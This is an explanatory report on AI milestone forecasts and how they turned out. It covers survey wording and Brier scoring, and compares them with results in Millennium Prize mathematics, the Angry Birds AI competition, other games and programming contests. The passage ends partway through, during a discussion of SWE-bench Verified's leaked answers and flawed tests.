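# When AI matches human experts at programming, Angry Birds and mathematics: milestone forecasts and what happened

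## What an AI milestone forecast is

An AI milestone forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will be able to do one specific task to a stated standard, such as writing a working sorting program or beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. It is easier to check than a forecast of "human-level AI" because it covers one task rather than all or nearly all of what people can do. AI researchers have given dates for such tasks in large surveys since 2016. Forecasts also come from professional forecasters, prediction markets and analysts who extend trend lines.

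As of December 2026, AI can do several of the tasks that recur in these forecasts. It has been writing simple programs such as quicksort, a standard sorting method, for several years, and coding agents (AI systems that carry a job through many steps) can now take on projects the size of a payment-processing website. Nobody seems to have publicly shown a program that beats the best people at Angry Birds. In mathematics, AI matches or passes the best entrants on problems from the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. It proves theorems good enough for top journals, though it is less clear how often it also chooses the theorems itself. It has also settled famous open problems. AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium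 Prize Problems* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

Whether those last two results are what researchers were forecasting depends on the exact wording they were given.

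### Task, standard, conditions, rules

A milestone needs a task and usually a human standard of performance, which varies widely between tasks. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, lists the tasks in the first large survey. A machine facing a randomly chosen computer game only has to play about as well as a novice. The standard for folding laundry is the median clothing store employee. For the full set of Atari games it is professional game testers, and for Angry Birds and the board game Go it is the best players.

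Then there are conditions on how the machine gets there. Go shows how much these matter. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, a couple of months before the 2016 survey went out, so "beat the best humans at Go" was history. The milestone on the list adds that the program may train only on as many games as the best players have played. AI Impacts estimated that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, a ratio of two thousand to one. With that condition attached, researchers thought the task had even odds of being possible only after about eighteen years, according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

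Other conditions cover autonomy (how much people may help) and cost. Most of the narrow milestones have no cost limit, so a result that takes thousands of agents counts the same as one produced on a laptop.

The last component is the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers one contest in one year. It resolved "No" in September 2017, with little room for dispute. The survey version of the Angry Birds milestone is harder to score because it has no date, number of levels, named opponents or judge. But a question about the 2017 challenge would miss a program that became good enough in a year without a contest.

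### The wordings that recur

Six milestones recur in this report. Their wording comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest of these surveys, which was run in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents and covered 39 tasks.

| Milestone | Task and standard | Conditions | First asked |
|---|---|---|---|
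| Simple Python code | Write "concise, efficient, human-readable" code for simple algorithms like quicksort | The system gets only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work | 2016 |
| Payment website | Build a site that can process payments, with frontend, backend and secure payment integration | From scratch, from a set of specifications, "without more input from humans" | 2023 |
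| Angry Birds | Play "better than the best human players" | The levels are new | 2016 |
| Putnam contest | Do as well as the best human entrants | None stated; the problems have known solutions | 2016 |
| Publishable theorems | Prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today" | "Routinely and autonomously", and the system has to come up with the theorems too | 2016 |
| Long-unsolved problem | Solve one problem from a list of long-standing open ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems | "Without more input from humans" | 2023 |

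Some of this wording is dated. The Python milestone was written when getting a neural network to sort a list was itself a research result, so it requires a system to write a program that sorts, not just to sort lists itself. It also requires the system to work from a specification and a few examples. Present-day language models have been trained on many copies of quicksort, so "given only" is hard to satisfy if read very literally. Hardly anyone reads it that way. Levermore (2023), a researcher who went through the 2016 tasks one by one, counted this one as met by February 2023.

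The word "today" in the theorem milestone ties the forecast to journals' standards at the time the respondent answered, even if AI later floods the journals with proofs and editors raise their standards in response. "Routinely" means that one good theorem would not be enough. Even a hundred would not be enough if mathematicians had chosen the theorems and given them to the AI to prove.

### How a few words change the answer

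If the survey had asked only when AI would help to solve a long-unsolved problem, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet the milestone. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has verified the argument, and nobody disputes that Claude contributed. But Alpöge says that he steered the search himself, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He began with an easier version of the problem and then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude came up with a key step near the end. The proof therefore does not meet a milestone that requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans".

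Navier–Stokes comes much closer to the machine described in the survey, which receives a list of problems and solves one. In OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, staff set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents had their Navier–Stokes resolution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. But OpenAI said that its researchers passed key ideas between the teams of agents during the work, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

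The survey has no judge to decide whether carrying an idea from one group of agents to another counts as "input from humans". A strict judge would probably say it does, because somebody had to recognise which ideas were worth carrying. A lenient one could answer that the ideas came from the machines and that a slightly better message system would have done the same job. The lenient reading seems closer to what most of the 2,778 respondents would have had in mind, but this is a guess, because they never had to consider the question.

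The Clay problem also has its own criteria, so a forecast date for "a Millennium problem" depends partly on how people interpret a text from 2000. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof solves the problem as written but relies on forcing, an outside push on the fluid that is absent from the problem as many experts imagine it. Some mathematicians may therefore regard the result as a loophole. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

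The broadest forecasts, which serve as a comparison for the narrow ones, are also sensitive to wording. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In each survey, researchers put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The lead-up to the questions also differed, so the change from "task" to "occupation" may not fully explain the gap.

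Definitions of HLMI also differ between surveys. An earlier survey, on which the 2016 team based theirs, required only that a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked about "almost all economically relevant tasks". The definition gets stricter from "most" to "almost all" to "every", so dates from the three surveys are not directly comparable, even though all three use the term HLMI.

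### Feasible, or publicly demonstrated

For the narrow tasks, survey respondents forecast when each would become feasible, meaning that a lab with top resources could get AI to do it in under a year. They were to ignore whether any lab would actually try.

A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible and that it was feasible some time before the demonstration. If a lab shows a result in September 2026, a lab starting in the autumn of 2025 was less than a year away from it, so the task was already feasible by then. Levermore accounted for this in his scoring by treating a task publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier.

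The lack of a public demonstration does not prove that AI can't do a task, because a lab may have done it privately or labs may not have bothered to try. Levermore thought his count of completed milestones was probably too low for this reason. The problem is likely to be worst for Angry Birds, which offers labs little money or prestige. A company whose AI beats the best programmers has a product to sell, and one whose AI solves a Millennium problem gets worldwide headlines. The lack of a winning Angry Birds program is therefore some evidence that the task is hard, but weaker evidence than the lack of a demonstration would be in mathematics.

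### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year, and the surveys try to collect these distributions. Each one is a curve that shows, for every future year, the chance that the milestone will have been reached by then. The curve starts near zero and never falls.

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve, since a questionnaire can't easily collect the whole curve. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form, which asks for the number of years until the chance of reaching the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years form, which asks for the chance of reaching it within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2016, the median fixed-probabilities answers were 2, 4 and 6 years for Angry Birds and 10, 50 and 90 years for publishable theorems, so respondents expected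 the mathematics milestone later and were far less sure of its timing.

Asking when a milestone will reach a given probability is logically equivalent to asking how probable it is by a given date, but people answer the two forms differently. When asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty hit, respondents gave a median answer of ten years. When asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, they gave a median answer of 27.5%. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate and averaged the two.

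To combine the answers, the survey teams fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, which covers only future dates and can have a long tail. They then average all the curves year by year. The 50% date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

The date at which the average forecast reaches 50% differs from the typical person's best guess, and it can move a lot when opinion is split. Suppose one forecaster is almost certain that a task will be feasible within ten years and another gives it practically no chance before thirty. Their average stays close to 50% from year ten to year thirty, so a small change of mind by either of them could move the 50% date by up to two decades. For tasks on which researchers disagree widely, such as mathematics, a shift of a few years between surveys may mean very little.

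### Scoring a forecast

A 50% date that passes without the event does not make the forecast wrong, since that should happen half the time. To judge a set of forecasts, a scorer picks a day, reads off the probability that each forecast gave to the milestone by that day, and compares it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

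Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person reports 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25, because each miss now scores 0.81.

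A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and Levermore notes that picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33. The Metaculus crowd gave the machines a 60% chance of winning the 2017 Angry Birds challenge. They lost, so the crowd scored 0.36 on that question, worse than if it had answered 50%. But a single question is almost no evidence of skill. Even a sound 60% forecast misses four times in ten, and it takes a large number of questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Milestone forecasts provide few questions, because many of the events are rare and some are one-offs.

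### Who makes these forecasts

AI researchers are the largest group of forecasters. They know the technology, but Grace and colleagues warn that they are not experts in forecasting, and in 2023 each researcher surveyed gave estimates for only four of the 39 tasks. Members of the public forecast on sites like Metaculus, and traders on markets such as Polymarket bet on which mathematical problems AI will solve. Some analysts extend past trends in test scores instead of polling people.

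Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, not necessarily experts in the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* puts the superforecasters' Brier score at 0.086, about the score someone would get by always giving 70.6% to things that then happened and 29.4% to things that did not. Williams reports that superforecasters the institute polled in 2026 gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. If the Riemann proof satisfies that question's resolution criteria, the forecast scores 0.81, far worse than 0.086.

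## How programs have done against people at Angry Birds and other games

AI has reached or passed expert level in several games that look harder than Angry Birds, but apparently not in Angry Birds itself. Nearly all the evidence on Angry Birds comes from one academic contest, the Angry Birds AI Competition (AIBIRDS), which began in 2012. Its latest published result seems to be from the 2021 edition.

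### How the competition works

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at structures of wood, ice and stone that shelter pigs. The player solves a level by destroying every pig, and earns points for damage and unused birds. Some birds have a power that the player triggers in flight. Blue birds, for example, split into three.

The organisers' goal is a program that plays new levels at least as well as the best people, according to Renz (2015), in *AIBIRDS*. This is very close to the survey milestone. A competing program gets a view of the screen, as a human player does, and sends back simulated mouse actions that set where to release the bird and when to trigger its power. It has no access to the weight of the blocks or the friction between them. The organisers supply software that outlines the objects in a screenshot, software that works out how to hit a chosen point, and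 a sample program, the "naive agent", which fires at a randomly chosen pig.

In the 2017 Angry Birds competition, programs had 30 minutes per round to solve eight levels that no team had seen (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018, *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*). They could take the levels in any order and retry them. A program's total was the sum of its best scores on the levels it solved. After the knock-out rounds, the four best programs played against people attending the conference. Each player, human or program, had ten minutes to solve four new levels.

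Playing against conference-goers is an easier test than playing against "the best human players", so a program that loses to most of them has clearly not reached the milestone, and even one that beats them all might not have.

### Why the game is hard for programs

A child can learn Angry Birds in a few minutes, but a program has to get several steps right in a row, and an error in any of them can ruin the shot.

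A program starts by finding the objects in the screenshot. The cartoon graphics make this fairly easy, but aiming requires precision. *AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023), a paper about the University of Bamberg's program BamBirds, reports that the bird may drop off the sling if a program misjudges the slingshot's position by more than a few pixels. To reduce such errors, BamBirds traces the path of each bird it fires and uses that path to correct its estimates of the sling's position and the scale of the scene.

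An Angry Birds program must then predict what a shot will do. A chess program can calculate exactly which position follows each move, but an Angry Birds program gets a shot's exact result only by firing. Some entrants rebuild the level in a physics simulator and try shots there first. However, the simulator's physics differs from the game's, and a small error in the position of one block can change how a whole tower falls. IHSEV, a simulation-based program from Brest in France, outscored BamBirds by 470,940 to 280,390 in the 2016 quarter-final and by 562,820 to 406,200 in the semi-final. It lost the final, which had the most complex levels, by 288,720 to 451,250. Three rounds are not many, but Wolter and colleagues saw a similar pattern with another simulation-based program in 2019.

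Even with good predictions, a program could not test every shot, because the angle, the force and the timing of the special power can all vary continuously. Many entrants narrow the choice with hand-written rules. BamBirds turns the picture into statements such as "this ice block supports that stone" and "that stone is above a pig". It then uses a rule to generate a possible shot, in this case hitting the ice so that the stone falls on the pig. Because the rules are written by hand, the program can find only the kinds of tricks its designers thought of.

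The hardest part for programs is probably planning several birds ahead. One level in 2017 had stone blocks resting on wooden supports. People could easily see that the first bird should break the supports, so that the stones would fall and expose the pig to the second bird. None of the programs solved it. They tended to aim straight at pigs or explosives without planning for later birds.

Wolter and colleagues describe a level that the player can win only by wasting a bird. The player has a blue bird and then a yellow one, which can break through two wooden pillars and hit the pig. If the blue bird hits the pillars first, stones fall and make the level unsolvable. BamBirds can't predict this, so it fires the blue bird at the pillars, finds no plan left for the yellow bird, and rules out that shot on its next attempt. Eventually it fires the blue bird harmlessly at a stone and wins.

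Programs have little time to learn by trial and error. A level can last two or three minutes, and the finals typically allow 20 minutes for eight levels, or about two to five tries at each. A program must also choose between using that time on an unsolved level and improving an old score.

### The matches since 2012

Teams had five weeks to write a program for the first match, in Sydney in 2012. People won, according to The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*. In 2013 a team from the Swiss university EPFL entered a program with a strategy for every type of level and an algorithm that chose a strategy based on earlier attempts. It did well on the more complicated levels but lost the match against people, according to EPFL's *Angry Birds*.

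For a few years the programs improved relative to people. Stephenson and colleagues report that half of the human participants did better than the best program in 2013, and a third did in 2014. In 2015 and 2016 the winning program ranked in the top eighth of the people who played.

The organisers made the levels considerably harder for the 2017 match, and 44 of the 45 human players beat all four programs. Sebastian Rudolph of TU Dresden had the highest human score, 178,290, and the university's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* credits him with "saving the honour of mankind". The best program, PlanA+ from Sejong University in South Korea, solved three of the four levels and scored 73,540. Eagle's Wing, a Canadian program that had just won the contest among programs, scored 43,830.

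The programs had learned to handle ordinary levels but not unusual ones. They had probably not got worse since 2016. Wolter and colleagues write that AI has not defeated even average human players, which fits the 2017 match but not the 2016 one.

In 2018 Eagle's Wing won again, beating BamBirds in the final, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*. In July 2019 the organisers raised the possibility that AI would overtake people that year, in *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019). BamBirds won among the programs that August, but Wolter wrote in *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* that beating human champions would "still take some time". Scores from the human matches of 2018 and 2019 do not seem to be public. People presumably won both, because *Hi-Phy* (2021), which presents physical reasoning tests built on the game, reports that no program had outperformed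 people in the match held after any competition.

The 2021 final was between two versions of the same program, BamBirds. Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University had taken its published code, found a weakness and fixed it, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions*. His version, Agent X, explored new shots more readily and beat the Bamberg team's newer version by 257,330 to 168,290. Agent X had lost to the same opponent by 270,200 to 312,910 one round earlier, so a single year's competition is evidently an unreliable measure of which program is better.

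### Which methods won

The most successful programs chose between several hand-written strategies. Renz notes that the winners of 2013 and 2014 both worked this way and that some of their strategies were very simple. Eagle's Wing had five strategies, such as aiming at explosives or at the blocks that hold up a structure. It used a modest amount of machine learning, trained on a small set of practice levels, to estimate which strategy would work.

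Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, did badly. AngryBNU, from Beijing Normal University, scored zero in the 2017 competition. It had scored about 1.38 million on 42 levels of the original game that teams could practise on, so Stephenson and colleagues concluded that it was fitted too closely to those levels. Even on those levels, it scored less than the naive agent, which fired at random pigs and scored 1.44 million. The naive agent also outscored five of the other nine entrants on the practice levels, which suggests that much of the sophistication in these programs did not help.

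The best learning-based entrant was DQ-Birds, which trained on about 115,000 game situations. It solved three of eight levels in a quarter-final and scored 185,869, against 290,020 for BamBirds and 405,260 for the leader. Wolter and colleagues date the quarter-final to 2017, but DQ-Birds was not among that year's ten entrants, and the University of Bamberg lists a program of this type under 2018. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) reports that in December 2022 the organisers' website still stated that no deep learning program had reached a semi-final.

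These failures are weak evidence against deep learning in general, which has mastered other games through huge amounts of practice. The competition's version of Angry Birds runs in real time and has few levels to train on. AlphaGo played nearly a thousand games against itself for every situation in DQ-Birds' training data.

### Where Angry Birds stands in 2026

Nobody seems to have published the result of a later match between people and programs, or claimed superhuman play since. BamBirds has a version labelled 2022, so some work continued after the last known final. BamBirds solved 99 of 131 competition levels in a test that allowed five minutes for each. But Wolter and colleagues were "pessimistic" about any program coming close to human performance in the near future.

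That judgement dates from 2023 and concerns specialised programs. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba on 34 Angry Birds levels, with no special training for the game. Each model looked at a screenshot and wrote a command with a launch angle and power. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 14 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and six for random shots. Much like the earlier specialised programs, the models had trouble setting off chain reactions and working out how one bird's impact would change the structure for the next.

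With so few levels, small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 4, a newer and generally stronger model, solved only 11. The human player was also far from perfect, so a model that matched the human's score would not necessarily rival the best players. More importantly, the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. People were ahead of specialised programs in 2021 and of untrained general-purpose models in 2025, but we can't infer from these results what a determined attempt could achieve in December 2026.

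### Other games in the surveys

The surveys also included poker, StarCraft, Atari and Go. AI has strong results in all of them, but these do not always match what the milestones describe.

| Game | What the milestone requires | Closest public result |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Pluribus, from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019 |
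| StarCraft II | Beat the best players at least half the time, using video of the screen | DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019 |
| Atari | Beat professional game testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard test set in 2020 |
| Go | Beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played | None seems to exist |

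Poker is the clearest success. Pluribus never won the World Series, but the milestone only requires playing well enough to win it, and tournament results depend heavily on luck. AlphaStar's success is more doubtful, because being better than 99.8% of players doesn't show that it could beat the best, and because it received lists of units from the game, while the milestone specifies video. Agent57 covered a standard selection of Atari games and needed billions of frames of play to master them.

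The Go milestone may be unmet for the same reason as the Angry Birds milestone. Programs have been far stronger than people at Go for years, so a lab has little to gain from building one that trains on only about as many games as a person plays. Meeting the milestone is also a harder technical problem, because it rules out the massive practice behind most of AI's successes in games.

### A clean match: Stratego

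Stratego was not one of the surveys' milestones, but a recent result offers convincing evidence of superhuman play. Each player has 40 pieces and can't see the ranks of the opponent's pieces until they clash, so a program has to act on guesses about them. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays far above the level of top humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

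Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost one and drew four, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, a public archive of the games. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. The conditions favoured Niemeijer, because Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout and he could look for weaknesses in one game and exploit them in the next. The online series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to do so, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

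No Angry Birds program has faced a test like this. In 2017, programs played four levels in ten minutes against whoever signed up at a conference. That was enough to show that the programs were weak, but a win in that format would not show that a program was better than the best people.

### Did Angry Birds resist AI, or did few strong labs try?

There is good evidence that few groups tried to build a program that could beat people at Angry Birds. The ten teams in the 2017 competition came almost entirely from universities, and none came from a leading AI lab. Much of BamBirds came from student projects and theses. According to the University of Bamberg, Eagle's Wing won in 2017 and again, unchanged, in 2018. The 2021 winner was a lightly altered copy of a two-year-old program. The competition computers were also modest. In 2017 the organisers raised the memory in each one from 4 to 8 gigabytes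 because AngryBNU needed more than usual.

But this does not prove that a strong lab would have succeeded at the time. In Stratego, expensive efforts that lacked the right method had failed to reach the level of top humans before Ataraxos. One of the earlier programs, DeepMind's DeepNash, played about 34 times as many training games as Ataraxos, InternetUA reports.

Unlike the Angry Birds programs, Ataraxos could practice very quickly. Its developers wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves per second, and the program played 163 million games against itself. Practice this fast looks possible for Angry Birds too. By 2017 researchers had a clone of the game and software that generates new levels for it, and Stephenson and colleagues suggested using the levels to train learning programs. The main risk is that skills learned in a clone might not carry over to the original, since inaccurate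 physics was also why the simulation-based programs fell short.

Lack of effort therefore explains the absence of reported results since 2021 better than it explains the programs' earlier losses to people. In the 2010s the game was hard for entrants' methods, and nobody knows whether a leading lab would have done much better. By 2026, beating the best players is probably feasible in the surveys' sense. This is an inference from progress in other games, and a match against strong Angry Birds players would be a much better test.

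## How far AI has matched expert programmers

AI now beats the world's best human competitors in programming contests, where problems are short and precisely worded and a computer marks the answers. The surveys' programming milestones mostly describe longer jobs on real software, which AI must do without human help. AI has met the easiest of these milestones and probably most of the others, but there is less evidence for the longer jobs.

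In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about four programming milestones besides simple Python code and the payment website. They worded all of them to rule out human input once the AI has its instructions.

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | Find and patch a flaw in an open-source project | The project has more than 100,000 users |
| Fine-tuning | Download an open-source language model and train it further | Its score on a benchmark chosen beforehand improves |
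| Replication | Repeat a study from a leading machine learning conference | That of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers re-test published papers |
| Research paper | Run a study on a given machine learning question and write it up | Good enough that a leading conference could accept it |

### Contests against people

Contests offer the most direct comparison between AI and expert programmers because everyone gets the same problems and the same amount of time. The problems are also new, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

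The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main contest for university students. At its 2025 world finals, each team of three had one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems, and a solution counted only if it passed every hidden test. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI says that its system worked from the same PDF and under the same time limit as the students, and that an official judge marked its submissions (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have put it second (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its combined time of 677 minutes is longer than five hours because ICPC adds up the times at which a team finishes each problem.

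Both systems ran under ICPC rules and supervision, but they were not official contestants and did not run alongside the human teams, according to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. VentureBeat attributes all 12 solutions to GPT-5, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved 11 and that an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last and hardest problem. ICPC scheduled its next finals for 15–20 November 2026 in Dubai, and no AI result from them seems to be public.

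The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary school students, who compete individually. In 2024 OpenAI's system scored near the median contestant and just missed a bronze medal. A year later the company's system ranked sixth against 330 people, The Decoder reports. In August 2026 a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA outscored every human contestant. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The gold medal threshold was 361.12. The human champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, according to *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

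NVIDIA's team ran the system before the problems became public and kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. But the result is unofficial because the olympiad's organisers did not supervise the run.

Much of the score comes from making many attempts and using the feedback on them. IOI splits each problem into subtasks, gives partial credit, and allows 50 submissions per problem. In the general version of the system, the model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem. Software groups similar programs, picks ten that differ from one another, and submits them. The model then receives the points each submission earned on each subtask and uses them to write another 200 candidates. After five rounds, it has used all 50 submissions.

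The larger of the team's two general models averaged 304 points on the 2025 problems with one attempt at each. With five rounds of this method it averaged 502, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. Making many attempts and learning from the marks therefore added about 200 points. Human contestants also get 50 submissions, but they can't write a thousand programs for each problem. The comparison is fair under the olympiad's rules, but it does not show that the model would beat Xu if each had only one try.

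Models far smaller than the ones that leading labs sell can now reach gold-medal level. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that did so on the 2025 problems from both IOI and ICPC.

IOI contestants are teenagers and ICPC teams are students, so neither contest includes all of the best programmers. The AtCoder World Tour Finals come closer. In an exhibition match at the July 2026 finals, an OpenAI system faced the human finalists on five algorithm problems. It solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E.

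The match was less one-sided while it was under way. Two hours in, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, said these problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, plus a small amount of software that lets it use more computing power on a problem. It had no internet access.

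OpenAI sponsored the event, but the margin is too large for that to matter much. The system had also improved quickly. Minaiev said it could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. In 2025 an OpenAI model had come second in AtCoder's other final, on heuristics, where contestants write programs to find good solutions to problems too hard to solve perfectly. It led early in the ten-hour contest before a programmer known as Psyho overtook it.

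Researchers also use old contest problems as benchmarks, so that they can compare models without waiting for the next contest. In September 2026 Ficek and colleagues published the following scores on one such benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each score is an average for a single attempt.

| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025, problems solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, problems solved |
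|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (NVIDIA's) | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's) | 40.7% | 45.8% | 66.4% |

The comparison leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the best LiveCodeBench Pro score in late 2026 is probably higher than 83.8%, though it can't be much higher because the maximum is 100%.

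### How tests on real software work

A contest problem comes with a complete specification, and a solution is usually one short program. Most professional programming involves changing a large code base that other people wrote, often from a vague bug report. SWE-bench (2023) tests this kind of work with real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. The result was SWE-bench Verified (2024), a set of 500 problems.

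One of these problems comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The bug report describes how Django searches its database even when someone tries to log in without a username. The model gets this report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix, and has to find the relevant code and propose a change. Django's developers solved the problem by adding a check that stops the login function early if the username or password is missing, but the model can solve it differently.

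Grading software then applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the Django example, such a test could try to log in without a username and count the database searches. The other set covers features that already worked, to catch changes that fix the bug but break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

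Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) had asked people to forecast the best score, and they report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that it rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and reached 70% by May 2025. They counted only single-attempt scores, since a software engineer fixing a real bug can't try five fixes and submit whichever one passes the hidden tests. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

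### Leaked answers and flawed tests

That month OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to models having seen some of the answers in training and to faults in many of the tests.

The answers leaked because the projects' code is public. It includes fixes that the developers made years ago, and AI companies train their models on such code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short snippet of the Django bug report, the model reproduced the developers' fix, including the function's name and the exact condition in the new check. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Given only the ID number of a third problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the solution.

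OpenAI found these cases by giving GPT-5 the correct fix and having it question the other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could have caused false alarms by giving away the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check for that and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The results show that all three models had seen some problems in training, but not how many problems each had memorised or how much its score would fall without them.

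To study the tests, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw was a test that worked with only one particular way of writing the fix. One problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires a feature that reads type labels. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests covered work that the description left out. In one case the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the model received a report of only one.

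These flaws put a rough ceiling on honest scores. The reviewers found about 82 flawed problems among the 138 they audited, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, not far above the record of 80.9%. The ceiling could be higher, because a model might guess what some of the flawed tests require, or lower, because some of the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit may also be flawed. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning included a detail from Django's release notes that was not in the problem description.

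Leaked answers raise scores and flawed tests lower them, and nobody knows by how much. A score of 80.9% is therefore good evidence that a model can fix many real bugs, but poor evidence that it could fix four out of five new ones. Small differences between top models are even weaker evidence that one is better than another, since a model can gain a few points by having seen more of the answers.

### What replaced the flawed benchmark

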